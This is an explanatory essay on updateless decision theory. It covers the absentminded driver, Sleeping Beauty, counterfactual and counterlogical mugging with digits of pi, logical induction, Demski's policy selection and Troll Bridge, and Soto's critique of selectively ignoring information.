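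An updateless driver can act well without deciding how confident he is that he is at the first junction, though a sceptic could say that this avoids a fair question, since he must be at one junction or the other. Suppose he always continues with probability ⅔, and a ticket pays $1 if he is at the first junction. If someone offers him a ticket at every junction, buying at price *x* gains him 1 − *x* on every trip and loses him *x* on two trips in three, so he should pay up to 60 cents. If the seller instead picks one junction at random from those the driver will reach on each trip, the driver should pay up to 67 cents. The two prices match the two rival credences, but he can work out both at the bar, knowing only how often the seller will make the offer.

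*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) makes a similar case about Sleeping Beauty. Armstrong presents anthropic decision theory as the version of UDT for problems of this kind. It uses the ordinary probability of the coin landing heads and the fact that Beauty makes the same decision at each awakening, without assigning a probability to which awakening this is. He argues that an evidential halfer and a causal thirder generally act the same way, so nobody can infer Beauty's credence or her decision theory from her actions alone.

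The theory's answer does depend on how much she cares about her other awakenings. Suppose she can buy a ticket on each awakening that pays $1 on tails. If she wants to maximise the total gain over all awakenings, she should buy at price *x* when ½ × 2(1 − *x*) exceeds ½ × *x*, which is true for any price below 67 cents. If she cares about the average gain per awakening, her limit is 50 cents. Changing only her values can therefore produce either the thirder's price or the halfer's. For a selfish Beauty who cares only about the awakening she is in, Armstrong says the answer depends on what "selfish" means. These differences don't arise in the driver's problem, because each trip has a single payoff and he wants it to be high wherever he is.

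Piccione and Rubinstein agreed with the updateless answer for a driver who can commit to a plan. They called following the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". They remained unsure how a driver who cannot commit should reason once he is on the road.

### Finding the best plan

The driver can find his best plan with a line of algebra, but larger problems are much harder. If an agent never forgets anything, a known method finds its best plan in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Tewolde and colleagues show that with imperfect recall the task is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The task remains hard even in games at most three moves deep where the agent can't tell any of its decision points apart. This is probably because, as in the driver's formula, the agent's probabilities are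 multiplied together once more each time it meets the same situation, so finding the best plan means maximising a polynomial that may have many separate peaks.

Checking whether a plan is stable is easier than finding the best plan, but a stable plan can be bad. Suppose an agent goes left or right, forgets which, and chooses again. Going right twice gives a payoff of 2, going left twice gives 1, and anything else gives 0. An agent that expects its other choice to be "left" does best to go left, so it can get stuck with a payoff of 1. A planner who compares whole policies, as in UDT 1.1, goes right twice.

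The best plan is always stable for the evidential pairing, and any plan that is stable for the evidential pairing is also stable for the causal one. Neither statement holds in reverse. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' games, the agent wins a prize of 5 if it goes left at one point and right at another, but it can't tell the two points apart. Taking a third, worthless option at both points is stable for the causal agent, because changing its action at only one point never wins the prize. The evidential agent rejects this plan because it could do better by randomising between left and right. But it can get stuck on a different plan worth 1, when the best plan is worth 1.25, because improving on it would require changing its actions in two different situations at once.

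*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) reports the same ordering for games with several players, and adds that the causal and evidential tests agree when nobody is absentminded. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) proved that every finite game has a stable plan of this kind. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) classified how hard it is to compute such plans when there are several players.

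Tewolde and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that, for a single agent, the causal pairing's stable plans are those where no small change in the probabilities gives a first-order gain. A computer can search for these plans by repeatedly adjusting a plan in the direction that raises its value. The search is still hard in the worst case, though almost certainly not NP-hard.

In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (February 2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues tested this approach on 61 problems. A commercial solver that guarantees the best plan finished only on tiny ones. Regret matching methods, which shift probability towards the actions the agent would have gained by taking, found stable plans far faster than the usual gradient methods, often by orders of magnitude, and those plans were worth at least as much. The speed is useful to an updateless agent, but these methods don't guarantee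 the best plan, which UDT requires.

### A simulated junction and a readable sign

In one group of the 2026 test problems, an agent can't tell whether it is in the real world or in someone's simulation of it. This uncertainty links the driver's problem to the problems involving Omega. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a person facing Newcomb's boxes should perhaps give some probability to being a simulation that the predictor is running to decide what to put in them. A causal agent might then take one box, because if it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to put the million dollars in that box.

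We can try the same idea on Counterfactual Mugging. Suppose that Omega makes its prediction on heads by running a copy of you and telling it that the coin landed tails. When you hear "tails", you may be the real person after tails or the copy after heads. If you assign each possibility a probability of ½ and care about the real person's money, paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, the same as before the toss. A causal agent would therefore pay without needing an updateless theory. But this works only if Omega predicts by running copies that can't tell they are copies. Nesov's agent knows that the coin landed tails, so it can't be the copy, and Omega might predict the agent's choice by reasoning about the agent, without running a copy. An updateless agent pays whether or not Omega uses such copies.

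Without the simulation, information has opposite effects on the agent in the two problems. If there is a readable sign at each junction, the driver continues at the first and exits at the second, which raises the value of the trip from 4/3 to 4. Even an unreliable sign helps. If there is a sign only at the second junction, and he can read it on one night in three, he should exit when he reads it and otherwise always continue. This is worth ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2, and he no longer needs to randomise. We should expect this from Good's theorem, since a sign changes only what the driver knows, and nobody is responding to how he would use it.

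The driver would give up to 8/3 units of utility for readable signs at both junctions, whereas an updating agent in Omega's game would pay not to see the coin. An updateless agent uses the same rule at both unmarked junctions because it has no way to use different ones. When the coin lands tails in Omega's game, the updateless agent could act on what it knows, but it pays because the policy it chose requires it to.

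## Does the answer change when the coin is a mathematical fact?

The driver and the agent facing Omega both get their information from outside, from a sign or a coin, but an agent can also learn by working something out. In September 2009, Nesov adapted his problem to this case in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, which replaces the coin toss with the parity of the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega tells you that it has calculated the digit, that it is 8, and that it is asking you for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay in the even case.

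A mathematical fact used like this is a logical coin, and the problem is known as counterlogical mugging. Someone who has never calculated the digit can reasonably give odd and even a probability of ½ each, and by those probabilities paying is worth $4,950, as before. But while a coin that landed tails could have landed heads, the 10,000th digit of pi could not have been odd, so the branch that contains the prize is impossible. You also don't have to wait for Omega to announce the result, because with enough time you can calculate it yourself. An updateless agent can easily go back to the beliefs it held before it looked at a coin, but it is harder to see how it could go back to the beliefs it held before it started thinking, since it has to think to choose a policy.

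### Where does the one half come from?

A LessWrong user called MBlume had raised a similar difficulty earlier that year without using any mathematics. In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, Omega looks at a marble in an urn. If it is red, Omega gives you 1,000 units of utility, provided you would have paid in the other case. If it is blue, Omega asks you for 1,000 units. A policy of paying is then worth

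EU(pay) = 1,000 × P(red) − 1,000 × P(blue)

which is zero when the two colours are equally likely, so the slightest lean towards one colour decides the matter. Now suppose you have studied the marble for years and your estimate has gone up and down. Other people have been betting on its colour in a prediction market you knew nothing about, and Omega shows you a chart of the prices. MBlume asked which of these probabilities belongs in the sum.

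Once Omega has shown you a blue marble, your current probability of red is 0 and you shouldn't pay. Earlier probabilities, such as last year's estimate and last month's market price, may disagree. The difficulty is easy to miss with a fair coin, because everyone assigns heads a probability of ½ until it lands. One reader noted that courts face the same problem when they have to guard against hindsight.

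A logical coin resembles the marble, since your probability can change at any step of the calculation. The exact probability matters less here because Nesov's stakes are unequal. If *q* is the probability that the digit is odd, paying is worth 10,000*q* − 100(1 − *q*), which is positive whenever *q* is above 1/101. So you should pay if you go by any state of belief that gives an odd digit at least a one in a hundred chance, and refuse if you go by the state you reach after finishing the calculation.

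### The case for treating both coins alike

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives an argument about an agent that writes its own successor. The agent can't yet calculate the millionth digit of pi. It has to write a program that will face Omega's offer with all the computing power it needs, and the program's wins and losses will go to the agent. The agent's only decision is whether the program pays when asked. Choosing "pays" is the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so an agent that assigns each parity a probability of ½ will write a program that pays.

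The program, however, can calculate the digit instantly. From its point of view, Omega is asking for $100 because 2 + 2 = 4. If a good decision theory has the agent do what it would have committed to doing, the program should pay anyway and keep giving weight to a world it can prove impossible. The 2012 post calls this startling but says there is no obvious way to avoid it for an agent that is willing to bet on digits of pi.

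One reader supported the parallel by imagining a safe that holds a piece of paper with an ordinary fact written on it. The combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Not knowing the fact is then equivalent to not having solved the problem, so it would be odd if the two called for different kinds of decision.

Wei Dai had shown a week earlier how much you might have to give up if you accepted the argument. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, you want only paperclips. Omega has calculated the millionth digit of pi and found it odd, so it has given you control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, an agent that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staples agent now asks you to hand over control, because you would both have agreed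 to swap control before either of you knew the digit. You would have agreed because the swap offered you a ½ chance of ten billion times as many paperclips. Dai asks whether accepting this argument would also commit you to deals you would have made before you knew the first digit of pi, or that 1 + 1 = 2.

One commenter answered that you should keep control, because both agents can calculate the digit and use it when they work out a joint plan, and the staples agent has nothing real to offer. When asked what he would have signed before the calculation, he changed his mind more than once and concluded that he no longer knew the right decision. Another participant replied that he was similarly unsure.

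### What is Omega supposed to predict?

The case for treating the two coins differently starts from a difference in what you learn. When you see a coin land tails, you find out which possible world you are in, but when you calculate a digit, you find out which worlds were possible in the first place. A policy for an ordinary coin has the same value under the prior whichever face you see. With a logical coin, once you are asked for the $100, you already know that the other branch is worth nothing. A commenter on the 2012 post thought that this broke UDT's assumptions and that the answer seemed to be not to pay.

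The offer itself also poses a difficulty. Suppose the digit is odd. To decide whether you get the prize, Omega has to work out what you would have done if the digit had been even and you had checked it. But if you had checked it, you would have found that it was odd.

In Nesov's solution, Omega finds the step where your program calculates the digit's parity, replaces the result with "even", and runs the altered program to see whether it pays. He argued that we do the same with an ordinary coin when we imagine someone who remembers tails instead of heads. He also suggested treating the digit's position as random. The 10,000th digit is 8 and the 10,001st is 5, so if Omega had picked one of these positions at random, the pick would be an ordinary coin toss and both branches would be possible.

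Dai asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega replaced "the 10,000th digit of pi" with "0", and how anyone could calculate what he would do if 0 were odd. Nesov thought the alteration would be harder for such a basic fact, but possible in principle. Dai came to think there was no objective answer and the result would depend on the details of Omega's program. He contrasted this with a version in which Omega predicts what you would do if *told* that the digit was even. That question has a definite answer, which Omega can find by giving your program that input.

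Dai also saw how an agent could justify paying without believing that mathematics could have been otherwise. Suppose Omega predicts by altering a copy of the agent's program. An agent whose check returns "even" can't be sure whether the digit is even or the agent is a copy whose check Omega has altered. It is therefore uncertain about its own code and should act as though it didn't know the digit. This argument resembles the earlier suggestion that you might be Omega's simulation, and it works only if Omega predicts in this way.

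Another proposal compares the lengths of proofs. If the digit is odd, then "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" both follow in ordinary logic, because anything follows from a falsehood. Omega could use whichever statement has the shorter proof. A proof based on the agent's rule for even digits will usually be much shorter than one that first calculates a million digits. An objector asked why an agent should lose the prize if the digit happened to have a very short proof. The reply was that a logical coin should perhaps be harder to settle than simple facts about the agent. Nobody would have committed to pay on "1 = 1", so it isn't clear that an updateless agent should pay on it.

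At a September 2013 workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that worked on UDT, one participant raised a version of this problem. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* requires a solution to pay Omega when the coin is a digit of pi, but to calculate the same digit when offered a straightforward bet on it. We saw the same combination in the game where the agent names the face of the coin and also pays. The participants' best attempt assigned weights to several mathematical theories, including inconsistent ones such as standard arithmetic plus the false claim that a certain digit is even. It estimated the consequences of each choice by sampling random proofs in these theories, but the participants had no way to decide which theories deserved weight.

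### Beliefs that improve with computing time

All these proposals need probabilities for mathematical statements that the agent hasn't yet settled. Uncertainty about such statements is called logical uncertainty, and Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, introduces it by asking for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. Standard probability theory doesn't supply the probabilities needed, because it gives probability 1 to everything that follows from what the agent is certain of, and the digits of pi follow from the definition of pi.

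Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is the best-known theory of logical uncertainty. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, a logical inductor is a procedure that treats each mathematical sentence as a stock and prices it each day, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. A share in "the millionth digit of pi is even" is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so its price serves as the sentence's probability. According to LessWrong's entry *Logical Induction*, it must be computationally difficult to win bets against these prices.

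If the prices for the parity of pi's digits stayed at 50 cents forever, a simple betting program could calculate the digits, buy the true sentences at a profit of 50 cents each, and increase its winnings without limit. A logical inductor sets its prices so that no efficient betting program can do this. The price for a digit that such programs can calculate must therefore move towards $0 or $1, while the price for one they cannot yet calculate can stay near 50 cents. The beliefs improve as the procedure runs, but these guarantees concern the long run. As Demski later wrote in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), there are essentially no guarantees for the beliefs at early times.

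### Choosing early and calculating later

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, which Demski published in December 2017, uses this gradual improvement to imitate an updateless agent. The agent has time to run a logical inductor up to day *n* before it acts, but it chooses its policy on a much earlier day, f(*n*):

1. It runs the inductor to day f(*n*) and stops.
2. It considers a list of policies. Each is a program that takes the prices on day *n* as input and returns an act. Using only the early prices, the agent calculates the expected utility of adopting each policy and picks the best.
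3. It runs the inductor on to day *n*, gives the new prices to the chosen policy, and does what the policy prescribes.

The later prices are now an observation that the policy can use, as the face of the coin was before. On rare occasions, which the early prices can't predict, the agent explores by adopting another policy. Without this exploration, an agent that wrongly thought a $10 note was worth less than a $5 note might never take the $10 and so never discover the mistake.

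With a logical coin, everything depends on what the inductor makes of the digit by day f(*n*). The table uses Nesov's stakes and a perfect predictor:

| Early probability that the digit is odd | Value of a policy of paying | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4,950 | pay |
| 0.1 | $910 | pay |
| 0.01 | $1 | pay |
| 0.001 | −$89.90 | refuse |

If the digit is too hard to calculate by day f(*n*), its probability of being even on that day is about ½, and the agent adopts a policy of paying. By day *n* it knows that the digit is even, and it still pays. The same policy can use the later prices to win a straightforward bet on the digit, so the procedure meets the requirements in the workshop notes whenever f(*n*) falls before the digit becomes known.

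In Gary Drescher's problem Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent gets less money because it calculates too much. The setup is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has less computing power than the agent. The agent can run the predictor's whole calculation, so it knows what is in the opaque box before it chooses. It then takes both boxes, because its choice can't change a result it has already calculated. The predictor can't run the agent's whole calculation, but it can work out that an agent like this will take both boxes. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

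In Demski's version, the predictor also uses a logical inductor, which it stops on a day between f(*n*) and *n*. This gives the predictor enough time to work out which policy the agent chooses, but not everything the agent calculates afterwards. On day f(*n*), the agent doesn't yet know what the predictor will do, and its beliefs associate a policy of one-boxing with a full box. It therefore adopts that policy and collects the million, even though by day *n* it could have calculated what was in the box.

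The best policy depends on how the predictor uses its forecast. If it fills the box whenever it thinks the agent is at least 95 per cent likely to one-box, the agent does best to one-box just over 95 per cent of the time, which adds nearly $50 to its average winnings. If the predictor puts in an amount proportional to its confidence that the agent will one-box, the agent does best to one-box every time.

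### How early is early enough?

Demski calls the procedure "a dirty trick" because someone has to choose f and the theory gives no rule for choosing it. If f(*n*) is too late, the inductor may already have settled the fact that the agent needed to ignore. A more slowly growing f can make the agent also pay on digits that are easier to calculate, but the agent then chooses its policies using cruder beliefs. If the inductor is stopped before it has settled whether 7 is odd, the agent could give up real money for the sake of a world where 7 is even. In Demski's view, an agent cannot pay on easier logical coins without taking stranger possibilities seriously. The agent also takes longer to learn sensible policies when f grows more slowly.

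A commenter said an artificial agent that ignored too much information might surrender control to beings we don't think exist, while one that ignored too little would miss opportunities to cooperate.

Starting earlier doesn't help if the unwanted information is there at the outset. Demski imagines a creator who examines an agent's code and runs it only if it would predictably plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting but would rather plant than never exist. If its early beliefs leave open whether it exists, it adopts a policy of planting. But if its axioms include a description of itself from which it can infer that it exists, it knows this before it chooses any policy and has no reason to plant.

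Wei Dai had suggested letting the agent decide how long to think. He wrote down this idea, UDT 2, in January 2011 and later published it in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. An agent using UDT 1.1 chooses a map from inputs to outputs, while one using UDT 2 chooses a program to turn itself into and how many steps of computation to spend before doing so. In Dai's rough version, the agent interrupts its reasoning at intervals to consider which program it would be best to become now. One option is always to keep thinking and reconsider later.

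Dai proposed UDT 2 because the time an agent takes can matter as much as its answer. In one of his examples, Omega fills the box only if an exact simulation of you chooses one box within 10¹⁰⁰ steps. You have 10²⁰⁰ steps and no direct penalty for using them. An agent that uses all of them and then one-boxes finds the box empty, because the simulation ran out of time. UDT 2 can take this into account and commit early.

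Demski considers his procedure close to UDT 2. It fixes the moment of choice in advance, but the policy it picks may include thinking longer and choosing again. In his 2019 essay he argues that neither solves the main difficulty. Thinking longer is a kind of updating, which UDT was supposed to avoid, yet thinking only briefly gives poor results. For UDT 2 to work, the agent would at least have to recognize early on how poor its beliefs are, so that it didn't commit itself too soon, and logical induction doesn't guarantee this. Dai wasn't very happy with UDT 2 either.

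### The troll under the bridge

A problem called Troll Bridge defeats Demski's procedure whatever f is, as long as f keeps growing. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow it up if the agent crosses as part of its exploration, and will leave it alone if the agent crosses because it judged that best. The agent should obviously cross, but it can argue itself out of doing so:

1. Suppose I can prove that if I cross, the bridge blows up.
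2. Suppose I cross anyway. With such a proof, I wouldn't judge crossing best, so I must be exploring.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if I can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to an explosion.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some sentence S, it can prove S itself. Step 4 has this form, so the agent can prove outright that crossing leads to an explosion, and it doesn't cross. The same theorem can also help programs cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses it to resolve self-fulfilling hypotheses in games between programs that reason about each other's behaviour.

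Demski's agent may start with good beliefs and keep crossing the bridge for a long time. Eventually, day f(*n*) is late enough for the inductor to take account of this proof. From then on, the agent crosses only when it explores, which is exactly when the troll acts, so its experience seems to confirm that the bridge is dangerous. Slowing f down lets the agent pay on more digits when the coin is logical, but here it only postpones the failure. Demski had not checked the proof in detail when he published it, though he was fairly sure of the result.

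### Does the impossible branch exist even as a supposition?

Garrabrant and others had hoped to build an agent that was updateless about mathematics without having to pick a moment. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* calls this goal "logical updatelessness", meaning updatelessness about computations, and explains why one promising prior, the universal inductor, doesn't achieve it. A universal inductor is a version of the logical inductor that runs without being shown any theorems, but it gives simple patterns higher probability, and "the digits of pi" is far simpler than "the digits of pi up to some distant place, and then something else". Given enough of the early digits, it therefore already assigns high probability to the correct later ones.

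*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a write-up of a discussion with Demski, asks what an agent with such beliefs would do in counterlogical mugging. The coin is a distant binary digit of a mathematical constant. If the digit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If it is 1, Omega gives the agent $2, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been 0. The agent works out the true digit before it chooses a policy.

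| Agent | Result if the digit is 1 | Result if it is 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Always pays | $2 | −$1 | 50¢ |
| Knows the digit, and pays only if told 0 when it is really 1 | $2 | $0 | $1 |

The last agent does best. When the digit is really 1, it collects the prize because its policy is to pay if it sees a 0. This policy costs it nothing, because it would see a 0 only inside Omega's supposition, and it can conclude that it is there before paying. When the digit is really 0, it keeps its dollar instead of giving it up for the sake of an impossible world.

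One objection is that Omega would also falsify the agent's calculation, so that the agent in the supposed world would find a 0 and notice nothing wrong, but there may be no clean way to do this. An inductor's betting programs find the digit by well-known methods, methods nobody has invented yet, random sampling, encrypted calculations, and calculations that check themselves for tampering. To deceive them all, Omega would have to change other facts connected with the digit, then facts connected with those, until it had changed all of mathematics. If it changes only the calculations it can find, two agents with the same knowledge and the same policy may get different prizes because one calculates in a more obscure way. On this view the problem is unfair because Omega rewards the agent's style of calculation.

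If this is right, logical updatelessness is less about caring about impossible worlds than about influencing the predictor's calculation. It also suggests a limit to how much the agent should ignore. Suppose an auxiliary bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the bit that Omega uses matches it three times in four. Always paying is worth ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = 50 cents. If the agent first looks at the auxiliary bit and adopts a policy of paying only when that bit is 1, it expects ½ × (¾ × $2 − ¼ × $1) = 62.5 cents. Looking helps because Omega leaves the auxiliary bit unchanged when it supposes that its own bit had come out differently. The agent should therefore update on everything that Omega's supposition holds fixed, and then choose its policy. If Omega's supposition changed the auxiliary bit too, the agent would do better to choose before looking.

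Not everyone accepts that the agent would discover that the supposition is false. In the discussion of Demski's essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), one participant found it unclear whether the agent should be able to discover the true parity, and expected that in the supposed world where the digit is even, the agent would eventually find it to be even. The two sides are describing different Omegas, and nobody has a theory for determining which one the problem refers to. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) still describes suppositions about the output of a fixed algorithm as "not yet mathematically well-defined". It avoids them by making the agent uncertain about which program it is running, much as Dai suggested in 2009. But its agent decides by conditioning on what it has learned, so the agent would presumably refuse Omega once it had calculated the digit.

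Demski concluded in 2019 that updatelessness still seemed right for ordinary coins but didn't seem to make sense for logical ones, though he was uncomfortable treating the two differently. His *Geometric UDT* (November 2025) proposes a compromise. It divides the prior into hypotheses, treats them as parties to a negotiation, and picks the policy that maximises the product of their gains over what an updating agent would achieve. For a single logical coin, the answer then depends on how one divides the prior. If "odd" and "even" are separate hypotheses, paying gains $10,000 under one but loses $100 under the other, so they reach no agreement and the agent doesn't pay. If a single hypothesis gives each parity a probability of ½, paying gains an expected $4,950 and the agent pays.

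## Can an agent learn everything first and then choose what to ignore?

In Demski's procedure, the agent chooses its policy while its beliefs are still crude, but there is no rule for how crude they should be. It seems easier for the agent to learn everything it can, about coins and digits alike, and then use only what helps, since knowing a fact doesn't force the agent to act on it.

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, rejects the idea that an agent can learn everything first and then choose what to ignore. The agent needs some procedure for deciding which facts to use. If that procedure depends on everything the agent has learned, the agent has already updated and loses whatever it hoped to gain by ignoring things. If it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, the agent is choosing by its prior, as an updateless agent would have done anyway.

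We can see this in the game where Omega pays $50 for naming the face of the coin and also asks for $100 on tails. If the coin has landed tails, the agent can ask whether each use of this fact helps. Using it to name the face wins $50, and using it to decide about the payment saves $100. The agent therefore names the face and refuses to pay, and it averages $50 like any other updating agent. To average $5,000, it would have to conclude that using the fact to decide about the payment does not help. It can conclude this only by counting the $10,000 it would have received on heads, which means judging by the prior, and it could have done that before it looked.

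Adding a second procedure to decide which facts the first may use doesn't solve the problem, because the agent then has to decide which facts the second may use. At some point the agent has to choose without relying on the facts in question.

Soto overstates the second half of his argument when he writes that such an agent is "not using the information in any way". An agent that chooses its rule by the prior can still name the face it sees. In the discussion under his essay, Soto agrees that an updateless agent may decide in advance to make an action depend on something it will learn later. His argument shows only that the agent can't also use what it learns to select the rule.

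### Why a filter doesn't help

One reader of Soto's essay thought it should be possible to design software that no information can harm, and suggested two devices. The first is a flag that tells the agent to ignore a certain fact in a certain situation. The second is a sandbox, a sealed-off program that does the agent's thinking and returns only true and useful conclusions, or nothing if it comes across something harmful. Soto considers the two devices equivalent and thinks both fail for the reason he has already given.

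Suppose Omega's coin is under a cup, and the agent has to accept or refuse the usual bargain. A sealed-off program checks the coin for the agent. If the coin landed heads, the program reports "heads", since knowing this wouldn't tempt anyone to refuse. If it landed tails, the program reports nothing. But an agent that knows how the program works can infer tails from the missing report, just as Bob infers from a hidden card that it must be High. To prevent this, the program must also report nothing on heads, which makes checking the coin pointless.

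Blind marking works because someone covers every name. If a colleague covered only the names she expected to sway the teacher, the teacher could infer from a covered name that he had strong feelings about that student.

A filter can be as simple as a rule that rejects any message containing a certain word, or as complex as a copy of the agent's whole way of reasoning. The copy would judge each fact better, but the agent can hardly predict what it will let through. The copy may also react to the news itself. If it sees tails and arranges its report so that the agent keeps the $100, Omega can predict this as easily as it predicts an ordinary refusal.

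Reading the information does no harm if the prior already determines what the filter does with it. For example, a filter might always pass the face of the coin to the part of the agent that names it, and never to the part that decides about the payment. An agent with this filter averages the full $5,000.

### Eight ways to ignore three facts

In Soto's formal account, an agent updates on a fact if some of its decisions would have been different had the fact been different. This sense is wider than the usual one. The planner who chose an umbrella policy by the prior still updates on the forecast in Soto's sense, because she carries the umbrella only if the forecast is "rain". An updateless commitment is a list of facts on which the agent will not update.

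Suppose an agent can learn three facts: how a coin landed, whether a distant digit of pi is even, and whether it is raining. Each fact is either on or off the agent's list of facts to ignore, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible commitments. An agent with an empty list may act on everything it learns. An agent that lists all three facts will behave the same way however they turn out. The other six commitments are partly updateless.

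One commitment is more updateless than another if its list of facts to ignore includes everything on the other's list and more. Ignoring both the coin and the digit is therefore more updateless than ignoring only the coin. But an agent that ignores only the coin can't be ranked against one that ignores only the digit, because each uses a fact that the other ignores. Mathematicians call this kind of ordering a lattice.

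So an agent can't choose which facts to ignore just by deciding how updateless to be. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the day on which the agent chooses its policy roughly determines how updateless it is, because the inductor has settled more facts on later days. Changing the day moves the agent along a single path through the lattice, and most combinations of facts are not on that path.

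Even eight commitments are too few for the game with the $50 prize, because an agent that ignores the coin can't name the face, and one that is free to use it may refuse to pay. Each item on the list has to pair a fact with a decision, such as "the coin, when deciding whether to pay". Three facts and two decisions make six pairs, and so 2⁶ = 64 commitments.

Some of these commitments may be the same in practice, because facts overlap. Suppose the three facts are whether one digit of pi is even, whether the next digit is even, and whether their sum is even. Any two of these determine the third, so an agent that uses two of them can't ignore the third. Only five of the eight commitments then differ: using all three facts, using any one of them alone, or using none. Soto doubts that realistic knowledge can be divided into fully independent facts.

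A real agent could learn any of infinitely many facts, so it can't list them all. It can commit to ignoring ten particular facts, or to using only ten. A more complicated commitment needs a general rule, such as ignoring every digit of pi whose position is a prime number, and the agent can follow a rule only if a finite program can carry it out. Georg Cantor proved that an infinite set has more subsets than a numbered list can hold. All finite programs fit in such a list, so most possible commitments have no program, and no agent can make them.

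That limit probably does an agent little harm, since it could never have described the missing commitments anyway. It matters more that the agent doesn't know everything its program will admit. It may know whether the program admits some facts, but there will be many it hasn't checked, and checking is itself a way of learning. Suppose the program excludes every digit of pi that is even. An agent that finds out that the program admits the 10,001st digit learns that this digit is odd.

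The agent therefore has to commit to a program based on its general features, without knowing what the program will ignore. It can study the program longer first, but each further step may reveal information that it would have done better not to use. Committing at once avoids this risk but makes a bad choice of program more likely.

### When it pays to know a digit

A digit of pi can be worth knowing for one purpose and worth ignoring for another. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of ½ to a certain distant digit's being even. There is a 10 per cent chance that a quiz host will ask whether it is even, with a prize of $2,000 for the right answer and no time to calculate. There is also a 1 per cent chance that Omega will offer its usual bargain on the digit without revealing it, with the $100 due if the digit is even. (This leaves aside the dispute about what Omega is supposed to predict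 when the coin is a mathematical fact.)

In the quiz, an agent wins half the time if it doesn't know the digit and every time if it does. Learning the digit is therefore worth 0.1 × ½ × $2,000 = $100. In Omega's game, an agent that doesn't know the digit says yes, which is worth $4,950. An agent that knows the digit and acts on it says no if the digit is even, so Omega never pays it. Not learning the digit is therefore worth 0.01 × $4,950 = $49.50.

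| What the agent does | From the quiz | From Omega | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learns the digit | $100 | $49.50 | $149.50 |
| Learns it and always acts on it | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| Learns it and acts on it only in the quiz | $200 | $49.50 | $249.50 |

If the first two rows were the only options, the agent should learn the digit. If the chance of meeting Omega were above about 2 per cent, it should stay ignorant instead, because the $100 gained in the quiz would no longer make up for the loss. Soto calls this a fundamental trade-off between the benefits of learning and of coordinating with the versions of oneself in other branches.

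But the third row does better than both. An agent that can foresee the quiz and Omega's offer can learn the digit now and resolve to say yes to Omega whatever the digit is. If the host allowed time to calculate, the agent could also wait for the quiz, work out the digit, answer, and then erase the result. Soto accepts that such an agent escapes the trade-off, but argues that agents usually don't know which situations they will face, or how a given piece of knowledge will help in them.

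Suppose the agent has made a rule for the quiz and for Omega, and then meets a situation that is on neither list. It needs a default. If the situation resembles the quiz, acting on the digit gains $1,000 on average. If it resembles Omega's offer, acting on the digit forgoes $4,950. Let *u* be the probability that it resembles the quiz. Acting on the digit is the better default when

1,000*u* > 4,950(1 − *u*)

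which means that *u* must be above about 0.83. The default therefore depends on what the agent expects of situations it hasn't thought of, and it has very little to base that expectation on.

A defender of UDT could reply that the agent doesn't need to draw up a list. When a new situation arises, it can work out which rule would have been best according to its prior, and follow that rule. This works for any situation to which the prior assigns a probability, even one the agent never thought about in advance, but not for situations the prior leaves out. Demski and Garrabrant accept this limit, writing that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

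The agent must also be able to keep what it has learned from affecting a particular decision. This is easy if the answer is stored in one place. But by calculating a distant digit, the agent may also learn a better way of calculating and understand mathematics better in general, which can affect its later choices in ways it can't trace back to the digit. A juror has the same difficulty when a judge tells her to disregard a remark. She can avoid citing it in the jury room, but she may not be able to tell how much it affected her impression of the next witness.

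### Ignoring observations but not calculations

A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* suggested a simple rule that falls between ignoring everything and ignoring nothing. The agent would be updateless about what it observes but update on whatever it calculates. It would pay Omega when the coin is ordinary. In the quiz example, it would learn the digit, act on it every time and expect $200, giving up the $49.50 from Omega.

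The commenter accepted this loss. He argued that such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and that bets like Omega's on mathematical facts are probably rare. When they do arise, the agent could often find a substitute, such as building another agent that is bound to pay.

Soto gave three reasons for doubting that this settles the matter. He first cited the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that there is no sharp boundary between truths that depend on meaning alone and truths that depend on how the world is. The commenter didn't see why this should matter to an agent with a definite prior and a definite channel for observations, since whatever comes through the channel is an observation and whatever the agent works out internally is a calculation. That seems a fair answer for a designed agent, and Soto himself was unsure whether the philosophical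 problem had practical consequences.

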